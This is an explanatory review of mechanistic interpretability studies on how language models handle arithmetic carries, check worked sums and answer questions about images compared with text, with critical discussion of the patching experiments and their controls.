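The "carry potential" measures everything to the right of a column, in units of that column:

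carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the raw sum one column to the right, r₂ the raw sum two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds column, this gives 20/10 + 23/100 = 2.23, or (78 + 56 + 89)/100. Dropping the fraction gives the correct carry of 2.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates this potential with some error and then, in effect, rounds down. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

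P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of the potential and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that are too low and the second those that are too high. Mistakes should therefore be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare halfway between two.

Qwen3-4B's errors follow this pattern. The best fit has σ ≈ 0.05 and accounts for 80% of the variation in the error rate. At the position Wen and colleagues studied most closely, 93% of wrong digits were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed a similar pattern. "Noise" here means that the size of the estimation error varies from sum to sum. The model does not behave randomly, since in these tests it always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

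With σ = 0.05, the answer 1113 would be very unlikely. The potential of 2.3 is six standard deviations above 2, so the chance of reading the carry as 1 is about one in a billion. But in 475 + 256 + 389 = 1120, the units digits add up to 20. The potential is then exactly 2.0, and the formula gives a 50% chance of a carry that is too low, which would produce 1110. That chance falls to 16% at a potential of 2.05 and 2% at 2.1. The estimate gets worse as more numbers are added. For sums of five numbers, σ rose to 0.25, and a potential of 2.3 would then give a wrong carry about 12% of the time.

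Wen and colleagues also found signs of a continuous carry in the model's final-layer vectors. The vectors cluster by the digit the model writes, and each cluster divides further by incoming carry. Clusters with the same raw sum form a path. For a raw sum of 20, as in the tens column above, the path runs from 0 with no carry, through 1 with a carry of 1, to 2 with a carry of 2. The vectors for off-by-one errors tend to lie between two clusters on a path.

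A test with probes suggests that the carry is less reliable than the raw sum. Combining the raw sum read by a probe with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, while combining the true raw sum with the carry read by a probe did so 90.5% of the time. The model itself got 86.3% of digits right.

The evidence that the carry signal causes the errors is weaker. When Wen and colleagues pushed a final-layer vector from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5, the model's answer changed from 4 to 5, and answers near the boundary needed a smaller push. But these vectors feed almost directly into the output matrix, so pushing one towards the cluster for 5 should favour the answer 5 whether or not the direction represents a carry. Wen and colleagues say they have not located the circuit that computes the carry.

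This account and the one-column lookahead make different predictions for sums of two numbers whose tens digits add up to 9. The potential at the hundreds is 0.90 for 140 + 250, 1.00 for 147 + 253 and 1.08 for 149 + 259. A model that uses only the tens digits to predict the carry should assign a carry the same probability in all three sums. A noisy estimate of the potential with σ = 0.05 would get the carry wrong 2%, 50% and 5% of the time. The narrow peaks in Qwen3-4B's errors favour the noisy estimate for that model, but Baeumel and colleagues didn't separate these cases for Mistral and Gemma.

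### Errors in multiplication

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (October 2026) tested whether the noisy-carry model also explains mistakes in multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from multiplying one-digit numbers to multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit number.

The noisy-carry model did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's errors in multiplying two-digit numbers. The best fit had an R² of −1.74, so assuming the same error rate everywhere would have worked better. Each column in a long multiplication adds up several products, so the carry potential can reach 17, compared with less than 3 when adding three numbers. Bolton and colleagues think that errors in computing and adding these products hide any effect of the boundaries. The result limits the noisy-carry model to addition for now, but it isn't evidence against the model there.

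They found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits. In the tens column, 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong digits had the same parity as the right digit (both odd or both even), compared with about 44% expected from random errors. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, although only the largest problems have digits there.

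Bolton and colleagues interpret the tens-column pattern as a sign that the model stores a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than its exact value, in line with the periodic number codes found in other models. The match with the helix formula is not exact, because the parity of the tens digit repeats every 20 numbers and the formula has no period of 20. Feucht and colleagues found neurons with that period in Llama 3.1 8B, but the Llama model in the multiplication study showed no such effect. Bolton and colleagues looked only at answers, so the explanation still needs testing inside the Qwen models.

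### How the accounts of addition fit together

Naganna and colleagues list heuristics, geometric representations and separate routes for the answer's size and last digit as alternative explanations of how language models do arithmetic, but these explanations partly describe the same thing at different levels. The table compares how a model would find the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95 under each explanation, and what it would use to find the rest of the number.

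| Account | Last digit | Rest of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Rules such as "ends in 5" raise the logits of 85, 95 and 105 | Other rules favour a range or a tens digit |
| Helix | An angle of 180° on the circle with period 10 | The period-100 circle and the linear term |
| Lookup features | A feature for 6 + 9 activates one for "ends in 5" | A separate route estimates the size |
| Digit circuits | The units circuit produces 5 | The other digit circuits, plus a carry from elsewhere |

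The overlap is clearest in Llama 3 8B. *Modular Arithmetic* describes a neuron in layer 23 that responds to results from 900 to 999. This is a range rule by the method of Nikankin and colleagues. The neuron also belongs to the hundreds circuit, because these are exactly the three-digit results that start with 9. A neuron in layer 19 that responds to even results belongs to the units circuit. A neuron for results ending in 5 could follow a modulo rule, form part of a period-10 circle and belong to the units circuit. Nikankin and colleagues described the periodic features found in earlier work as part of a more complex mechanism.

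The accounts differ over how the digits combine. If each digit has its own circuit, changing the units digit should not change the tens digit. If the model combines a last digit with an estimate of overall size, as the helix and Haiku's two routes suggest, it should output whichever number ending in the new digit is closest to the estimate.

One experiment could distinguish these predictions by running the model on 40 + 31 = 71 with the activations of its units neurons replaced by those from 20 + 39 = 59. Separate digit circuits would give 79. A model that combines size with a last digit should prefer 69, because 69 is only 2 away from 71 and 79 is 8 away. Neither sum involves a carry, so a missing carry couldn't explain the result. The heuristic account makes no clear prediction unless we measure how strong each rule is, because a rule for results between 60 and 80 supports both answers,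 while a rule for a tens digit of 7 supports only 79.

The carry test in Llama 3 8B gives some evidence that the model processes digits separately. When the researchers changed the last digit of 578 to 2, the model favoured 572 over 582, although 582 is slightly closer to 578. But 572 is 6 away and 582 is 4 away, so an imprecise estimate of size might not distinguish them.

It is less clear whether any of this amounts to an algorithm. If it does, the model computes column sums and carries for every problem and combines them the same way each time, but with limited precision. This fits the finding that raw sums and carries can be read separately, and the roughly constant failure rate at close carries in very long sums. Alternatively, the model may add up the effects of many simple rules, without computing a carry as such. This would also produce mistakes near boundaries, where the ranges of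 neighbouring rules overlap, so the pattern of errors can't settle the question.

A better test is to change only the carry and see whether the rest of the answer changes to match. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried this on Olmo 3 7B while the model wrote out its working. Dalton paired problems that had opposite carries into one column, chosen so that changing the carry should alter one digit of the answer. Dalton could decode the carries with probes, but could not control them by pushing activations along the probes' directions. Swapping a learned part of the activations produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs for the fully trained model and 1.6% for a version from an earlier stage of training. Ordinary activation patching never produced the predicted answer.

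According to Dalton, no earlier study had found a representation that could change a digit, update the carry correctly and leave the rest of the calculation intact. The failed interventions are weak evidence against a simple, localised carry, but they don't rule out one spread over many layers or positions. They may also have failed because the model recovered the original carry from the working it had already written.

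Repeating the test on answers without written working would remove that second possibility. In 396 + 203 = 599, adding a carry to the tens column should change the answer's tens digit from 9 to 0 and carry 1 to the hundreds. A model that passes carries along would answer 609. If the intervention changed only the tens digit, the answer would be 509.

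## Why small models miss errors in worked sums

A language model can accept a wrong answer to a sum that it can solve correctly. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied this in four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. Each model read a word problem with a worked solution and had to say whether the solution was valid. One invalid solution was "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." When the text stopped at the equals sign, all four models predicted the right answer every time, yet they usually failed to tell solutions like this one from correct ones.

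### One error or the same error twice

Each solution states a number twice, as the result of the sum and as the final answer, so an error can appear in either one or in both.

| Solution | Error in | Do the stated numbers match? | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | Neither | Yes | Valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | Result | No | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | Final answer | No | Invalid |
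| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | Both | Yes | Invalid |

Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote eight templates. From each, they generated 6,000 pairs of prompts for errors in the result and another 6,000 for errors in the final answer. Each pair contains a solution with an error and the same solution without it. The numbers to add have one digit, and the right and wrong sums all lie between 10 and 19. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both solutions correctly, so a model that always answers "valid" scores zero and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

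| Model | Error in result | Error in final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

A program that compared the two stated numbers without adding anything would score 100%, 100% and 0%. Qwen2.5-Math's results are very close to that, so its near-perfect scores on single errors are not evidence that it checks the sum.

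### A circuit of a few hundred edges

Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find the circuit that produces the verdicts. This method scores the connections between components, called edges, instead of the components. Each score estimates an edge's effect on the logit difference between "invalid" and "valid", using a single gradient instead of an average over several. They scored every edge at every token position on 5,000 pairs per template. They started the circuit with the 100 highest-scoring edges and added 20 more at a time until it reproduced between 99% and 101% of the full model's logit difference on the other 1,000 pairs.

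The resulting circuits have roughly 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total. Some might have been smaller if the search hadn't started at 100. The researchers kept only pairs that the model judged correctly, so the circuits show how the model checks successfully.

A worked sum can have an error in the result ("5 + 8 = 16") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). Redoing the sum would expose the first error but not the second, where the sum is right. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, 53 edges appear in all eight templates' circuits for final-answer errors, and 49 of them also belong to the circuit for result errors. Those 49 edges alone keep 83% of the logit difference for final-answer errors and 79% for result errors. Given this overlap, the model is probably comparing the stated numbers in both cases. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Math, whose 20 shared edges keep only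 47%.

### Heads that compare two stated numbers

Most of the important edges lie in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. One of the attention heads there is head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers. The model reads 13 as two tokens, "1" and "3". When the second digit of the final answer is the same as the second digit of the result, the head puts a lot of attention on the pair. When they differ, it doesn't. (The first digits always match, since every number from 10 to 19 begins with 1.)

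Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads like this consistency heads and found several in each model. Llama 3.2 has them too, although it doesn't split numbers into digits. Other heads do the opposite, showing high attention when the numbers differ.

Such a check misses a repeated error because the two wrong numbers still match. To test whether the heads control the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 1.5B on solutions with a repeated error, but gave six consistency heads the attention patterns they have when only the result is wrong. For comparison, they did the same with six randomly chosen heads. Changing the consistency heads' patterns greatly improved accuracy, with similar improvements in the other three models. The researchers conclude from the contrast with the random heads that a few consistency heads can control the verdict.

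The patch sends later layers a false signal that 16 and 16 differ, and the model then correctly rejects the invalid solution. This is good evidence that the verdict depends on whether the numbers match. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the patch also multiplied the copied attention by 3.1, giving these heads far more influence than they could normally have. The comparison with random heads also slightly favors the six consistency heads. Those are all in layers 12 and 13, while the random heads are scattered from layer 1 to layer 27, and a head in the last layer has almost no chance to affect later computation.

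### The right sum arrives too late

The models can add 5 and 8, but they appear to compute the sum too late to use it when checking a solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a second circuit, the one that predicts 13 after "5 + 8 =", and found its edges mainly in the upper layers. They also trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the model's activations on solutions with a repeated error, where 13 appears nowhere in the text. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the upper layers, well after the consistency heads.

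This order matters because a head in layer 12 can read earlier tokens only in the state they have when they enter layer 12. A sum that first appears in layer 22 at "5 + 8 =" therefore can't reach a layer 12 head at "16 apples", even though "16 apples" comes several words later. Only heads above layer 22 can read it. If the model writes its answer down, the number becomes an input token and every layer can use it.

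Sun and colleagues showed that the late layers hold enough information for a useful check. In Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on late activations predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to get a three-digit sum wrong. Similar classifiers worked on steps within longer solutions. When the researchers used them to choose which steps the model should redo, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong.

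The timing explanation only partly fits the four models, though. Probes can read the sum fairly well in the middle layers of Phi-3 Mini, which is the best of the four at catching repeated errors. But they can also read it moderately well in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math, which is the worst.

### Copying layer 22 into layer 1

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points without greatly reducing its accuracy on solutions with an error only in the result. Similar transfers worked well in Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 Mini but gave Llama 3.2 only a modest gain. Back-patching, which other researchers use on visual tokens, also moves late activations to an earlier layer.

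This is the best evidence for the timing explanation, since the added information came from the model itself. But the intervention also supplies the answer. At the first digit, the model has read "5 + 8 = 1" and is predicting what comes next, so layer 22 probably contains the 3 of 13. The researchers added this information at the position of the 6 in 16. A consistency head that compares that position with the 6 in "16 apples" may now find a mismatch. If so, the model is still only comparing stated numbers, and the researchers have in effect corrected one of them. The experiment would then show that the existing check can use the right sum when someone puts it there, but not that the model would use the sum if it had computed it earlier.

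The gain might also arise because any large disturbance in layer 1 pushes the model towards "invalid", one of only two verdicts it can give. Bertolazzi and colleagues report no control with a random vector or with the state from a different sum. They also don't say whether they intervened in the same way on the error-free solution in each pair. If they did, and the model still called those solutions valid, a general push towards "invalid" can't explain the gain.

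Two later studies show why such controls matter. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied activations from worked solutions into runs where the model had to answer immediately. When they replaced the activations in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still gave the right answer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, moved the output of an attention head from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control that left the operation unchanged, so the increase doesn't show that the operation was transferred.

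For the apples problem, the useful controls would be these:

| State added to "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." | Verdict if the model compares the added sum | Verdict if any disturbance will do |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 + 8, which gives 13 | Invalid | Invalid |
| From 7 + 9, which gives 16 | Valid | Invalid |
| Random vector of the same length | Valid | Invalid |

Testing the timing explanation would require varying the layer at which the sum is added. If the sum arrives too late for the consistency heads to use, adding it should help at any layer below 12 and stop helping soon after layer 13. If adding it at layer 18 still helped, something above the consistency heads must be able to use it, and timing would be a poor explanation for why the model normally doesn't use the sum.

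The intervention therefore makes timing a plausible cause but does not establish it. The method also does not carry over easily to longer problems. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5 3B could distinguish right from wrong solutions to competition-style mathematics problems very well. Yet replacing activations in a new attempt with ones from a correct solution cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two cut it to zero. The copied activations came from different text and may not have fitted the new context, a problem that adding one digit to a fixed template avoids.

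### Larger models and reasoning models

The experiments cover only single-digit addition in four small models that had to give a one-word verdict. The method used to find the circuits is approximate and may miss components. An earlier version of the paper said the separation seems to explain why "current LLMs" miss simple errors, but in the published version Bertolazzi and colleagues limit this claim to "smaller-sized LLMs".

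Smaller models seem more likely to copy a wrong answer. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave Qwen2.5 1.5B correct worked solutions to word problems but replaced the final answer with a wrong number. The model gave the right answer only 7.6% of the time and usually copied the wrong number. When Liu cut off the solution before that number, the model was right 39.9% of the time, so it could often have finished the calculation. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights copied an inserted wrong number at most about 30% of the time.

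Larger models may also have checks that don't depend on matching. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, where there is no second number to compare. The activations just after the model's answer predicted better than its stated confidence whether it would later reject that answer. Patching showed that these activations affect the verdict. Even so, Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) gives some evidence of a correction in the late layers of Qwen2.5 72B, which counteracts the model's tendency to write a minus sign where a plus belongs.

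Models trained to reason in writing can check numbers they have already written. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each attempt, then marks it as right or wrong. Switching off three of its 576 attention heads made it reject nearly all its correct solutions. The heads used for this check attend to the target in the prompt, so the model is again matching numbers. Matching is a sensible method here because the target is correct by definition, but the model would presumably accept an attempt whose miscalculated result matched the target.

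The same kind of intervention had a less lasting effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, even though it involved 351 heads. The model usually marked the correct solution as wrong, then wrote "Wait", redid the sum and accepted the solution. Writing the sum out again is one way to avoid the timing problem, because the new result enters the network at the first layer.

However, timing can't explain every missed error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, then let the model continue. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. With a drop of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from about 28% of those in its own answers. The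 arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model treats its own text.

Tsui traces this to training data, because ordinary training examples rarely show anyone correcting themselves, while examples written by reasoning models do so constantly. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the gap by 89.3%. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made naturally and failed to catch, and presented them as a user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer to most of these problems, unlike in the apples example, where every model could add 5 and 8.

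## Why the same question is harder when asked about an image

Qwen2-VL 7B, an open vision-language model (VLM), gets 99.2% of calculations such as "56 + 14" right when they are given as text, but 67.6% when the same characters are shown in an image. The same language decoder produces the answer in both cases. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits that VLMs use for the text and image versions of a task to find the source of this gap. Their explanation resembles the one for missed errors in worked sums, in that useful information forms in the later layers, too late for the parts of the model that would use it.

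### Five tasks in two versions

Each prompt contains a question and the data it refers to, given either as text or as an image. In the counting task, the text is a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" and the image shows objects of the same kinds. The arithmetic images show a calculation in black characters on a white background. In the colour-ordering task, the model has to name the colour of an object by its position, such as the third of four from the left. Factual recall questions are about a person or landmark, given as a name or a photograph, and in sentiment analysis the model has to say whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The model has to answer every prompt with one word or number.

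The table gives each model's accuracy on both versions.

| Model and version | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, text | 79.3% | 99.2% | 86.8% | 73.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, image | 70.9% | 67.6% | 74.2% | 68.1% | 92.6% |
| Pixtral 12B, text | 49.3% | 25.7% | 77.4% | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| Pixtral 12B, image | 66.1% | 22.7% | 80.6% | 45.0% | 69.7% |
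| Gemma 3 12B, text | 89.3% | 99.0% | 76.1% | 80.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, image | 73.4% | 87.5% | 46.0% | 66.5% | 92.6% |

The models do better with text than with images in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Both exceptions come from Pixtral, which does much better with images on counting and slightly better with them on ordering colours. Pixtral also does badly on arithmetic in either form, so its gap there is small.

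Some tasks require extra steps when the question is asked about an image. A model shown a photograph of Dennis Rodman must first recognise him, whereas the text prompt gives his name. In colour ordering, the model must find the objects in the image, while the text already lists their colours from left to right. The two versions match most closely in arithmetic, where the image contains exactly the same characters as the text.

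### Few shared components

Nikankin and colleagues divided each prompt into three groups of token positions. The data positions hold the image or the text that replaces it. The query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. This division lets them compare the circuits stage by stage, even though an image takes up many more positions than a short text.

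They scored every attention head and MLP neuron at every position with attribution patching, then kept the highest-scoring ones until the circuit passed 80% faithfulness. They report that text circuits contain an average of 7% of the model's components and image circuits 15%, although the sizes they list for individual models and tasks average about 5% and 13%. Image circuits would be larger in any case, because a neuron counts as a separate component at each position and an image has more positions.

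To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of components that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose the text circuit has 100 components at the query positions, the image circuit has 200, and they share 60. Together they contain 240 different components, so the overlap is 60/240 = 0.25. Some of that would occur by chance, so the researchers corrected it using random circuits of the same sizes:

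normalised overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

If the random circuits have an overlap of 0.10, the normalised overlap is 0.15/0.90 = 0.17. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. The researchers calculated this separately for heads and neurons, because neurons far outnumber heads, and averaged the two. At the data positions, where no single image patch corresponds to a given text token, they compared which heads and neurons appear in each circuit, ignoring position.

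The average overlap between the text and image circuits is 18%. It is close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. The low overlap at the query positions is surprising, because the model reads almost the same words there in both versions.

The measure probably makes the circuits look more different than they are. If one circuit is three times as large as the other, their raw overlap can't exceed a third, even when the larger one contains every component of the smaller. The random circuits only set a lower limit. Nikankin and colleagues don't report how much two circuits for the same text task would overlap if they came from different sets of prompts. If that figure were 40%, an overlap of 12% between text and image would be much weaker evidence that the circuits differ than if it were 90%.

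### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two circuits that share few components could still perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by replacing one part of the text circuit, such as the part at the query positions, with the matching part of the image circuit.

1. At the data and generation positions, they keep the components of the text circuit.
2. At the query positions, they keep the components of the image circuit instead.
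3. They ablate everything else and measure faithfulness on text prompts.
4. They do the reverse on image prompts and average the two results.

The swap changes only which of the model's own components stay active; it doesn't move any activations from a picture into a text. The researchers put the results on a scale from the faithfulness they got by swapping in random components to the faithfulness of the original circuits.

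Swapping the query or generation components had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data components reduced it to the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the components that process the question and produce the answer differ between the text and image versions but have the same function, while the data components work in different ways.

Another possible explanation for the successful query swap is that both circuits share the few heads that have most of the effect on the answer. The swap would then succeed even if the other components were not interchangeable. The overlap measure does not capture this because it counts every component equally. Removing the shared components before the swap would show whether the remaining ones are interchangeable.

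The failed data swap is less surprising, since components that combine the digits of a typed number may be useless for an image patch. Nikankin and colleagues infer that data processing is the main cause of the accuracy gap, but the swap shows only that the model processes images differently from text, not that it processes them worse. The image encoder may also lose information before the visual tokens reach the language decoder, and the circuits would not show this loss because they describe only the decoder.

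For arithmetic, the circuits also cover only part of the answer. All three models split numbers into digits, and the researchers scored components by their effect on the answer's first token. For 56 + 14 = 70, the circuit contains the components that help the model choose 7 over the first digit of another answer. If models use different neurons for different digits, as work on digit circuits in text models suggests, this circuit may leave out the neurons that produce the 0. Overlap and swap results for the first digit therefore can't explain why a model answers 71 when given the same picture.

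### Copying late visual tokens into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues next asked what changes at the data positions as an image passes through the decoder. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between every visual token and all the data tokens in the text version of the same prompt. Cosine similarity is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. They kept the highest similarity for each visual token and averaged these values over the image.

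The visual tokens became more similar to the text tokens in deeper layers, but patching showed that attention heads had already moved information from the image to the question and the answer by then. Those heads can't use the representation a token has in a later layer, as with the sums that arrive too late in worked solutions.

The researchers reasoned that visual tokens might be more useful if their later, more text-like versions were available earlier. They tested this with back-patching.

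1. They run the model on an image prompt and record the vectors at all the visual token positions in a late layer.
2. They run the model again on the same prompt. When it reaches a chosen earlier layer, they overwrite the visual tokens with the recorded vectors.
3. The model continues from there, so the question's tokens can now read the later version of the image.
4. They try many pairs of layers, copying one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time, and keep the setting with the highest accuracy.

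For arithmetic in Gemma 3 12B, the best setting copied layer 32 into layer 5. The method needs no training but does require a second run of the model.

Across the five tasks and three models, back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which Nikankin and colleagues estimate to be 32% of the accuracy gap. The gains vary widely and don't follow the size of the gap.

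| Model and task | Accuracy gap before | Gain from back-patching |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B, factual recall | 38.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, colour ordering | 30.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Pixtral 12B, sentiment | 28.6 points | 17.8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, sentiment | 6.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Pixtral 12B, colour ordering | None (images better by 3.2) | 4.0 points |

Sentiment in Pixtral accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. Without it, the average gain over the other 14 cases is about 3.7 points. Two of the three largest gaps hardly changed. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that factual recall may need more processing at the question's positions, where the model has to work out whom or what the photograph shows.

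Back-patching also helped Pixtral with colour ordering, where the model was already more accurate with images than with text. There was no gap with text to close on this task, so the method must improve the model's use of images in some more general way.

Back-patching also raised accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. On 3,000 questions, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma 3. These questions have no text version, so the results can't be used to measure how much back-patching narrows the gap between accuracy on images and on text.

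When the researchers sent the visual tokens back repeatedly, up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. They think each round takes the vectors further from anything the earlier layers received during training.

### Whether late alignment causes the gap

Back-patching adds no information from outside the model, so the gains show that the decoder can do better with the same image. To conclude that late alignment with text causes the accuracy gap, one also has to rule out other explanations for the gains.

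Some of the reported gains from patching may come from how the layers were chosen. For Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, Nikankin and colleagues describe a search over 195 pairs of layers and three window sizes, or 585 settings. They kept the best setting for each task and don't describe using a separate set of prompts to measure its gain. Suppose a useless patch changes 10% of the answers, each as likely to become right as wrong. On the 245 sentiment images, accuracy would typically move up or down by about 2 points, and the best of 100 independent settings would appear to gain about 5. On 3,000 VQAv2 questions, the best would appear to gain only about 1.5. Selection could therefore account for many of the smaller gains on the five tasks, but probably not for the gains on VQAv2 or Pixtral's 17.8-point gain.

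The improvement might come from extra computation rather than similarity to text, because a visual token that returns from layer 32 to layer 5 passes through many of the same layers twice. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the text versions, where the data tokens are already text. Text gained less than images in roughly 79% of cases.

This comparison favours images, because the text versions often had almost no room to improve. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy can rise by at most 0.8 points on typed arithmetic, but by up to 32.4 on pictured arithmetic. If the extra layers corrected a tenth of the errors in both versions, images would gain 3.2 points and text less than 0.1. The control would then seem to support the alignment hypothesis, even though the extra layers had helped both versions equally. On factual recall, where the text versions did have room to improve,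 the control gained more than back-patching in over half the cases for Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3. Comparing the share of errors corrected would be fairer than comparing points gained.

The loss from repeated back-patching is some evidence against the idea that more computation is always better. But it doesn't rule out a benefit from one extra pass, because later rounds may do harm for the reason the researchers give.

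The best layers for Qwen2-VL also fit poorly with an explanation based on late layers. The best reported results came from copying vectors from around layer 11 to around layer 7 for arithmetic, and to around layer 6 for factual recall. Layer 11 is less than halfway through the model and outside the range of source layers that the researchers say they searched. If the reported layers are right, arithmetic from images benefited from about four more layers of fairly early processing. A better test of alignment would compare pairs of layers that add the same amount of processing but increase similarity to text by different amounts.

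*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support for the claim that visual tokens have little influence in late layers. The paper replaced computations at the visual tokens with fixed averages in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models. The models often tolerated this in many of the late layers, but accuracy dropped sharply when the replacement extended into the middle ones. This is what one would expect if the useful information had left the image positions by the late layers.

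Results from PaliGemma 3B, a smaller VLM, are harder to reconcile with the alignment account. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found that copying visual tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 hardly changed the model's output. They conclude that visual tokens change little as they pass through the decoder. If that were true in general, back-patching would make little difference. But the output would also stay the same if no later component read the image positions, even if the tokens had changed a lot.

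Even a reliable link between similarity and accuracy wouldn't show that one causes the other. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, show the difference between prediction and causation in three models that take audio as well as images. They gave each model the same questions with matching sounds or pictures and trained a probe to predict when the two answers would differ. The information that predicted disagreement lay mainly in two directions of the vector at the answer position. Pushing the vector along those directions changed the models' answers no more than pushing it in random directions. Pushing it along the three directions that carried the answer had a large effect, and doing so for only one of the two inputs made the answers disagree.

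Most of the accuracy gap in the three VLMs therefore remains unexplained. Back-patching closes about a third of it, and some of that improvement may come from extra computation and a favourable choice of layers. The rest of the gap could arise in the image encoder, or from visual information that reaches the question but has too little effect on the answer.

### The accuracy gap in newer models

The three models in *Same Task, Different Circuits* came out in 2024 and early 2025, and newer VLMs are much better at handling images. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between text and image questions in 42 models. They replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. This produced 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

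All 42 models were less accurate with the pictures. The gap averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2 8B. It was 6.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-5.2, and 22.3 for Qwen2-VL 7B, one of the models in the circuit study.

The extra prompt length doesn't explain the losses in accuracy. When Hua and colleagues restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size, all nine models scored within one point of their accuracy on the text version. They also tested pictures that showed the missing words as printed text.

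| Model | Words as text | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 70.7% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

In seven of the nine models, most of the gap appears only when the model has to recognise what a picture shows, and reading printed words adds little to it. In the other two, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 1B, both weak models, over 90% of the gap appears as soon as the words are shown as an image. Qwen2-VL's difficulty with arithmetic in images that contain only characters therefore seems to be a problem that stronger models have largely overcome.

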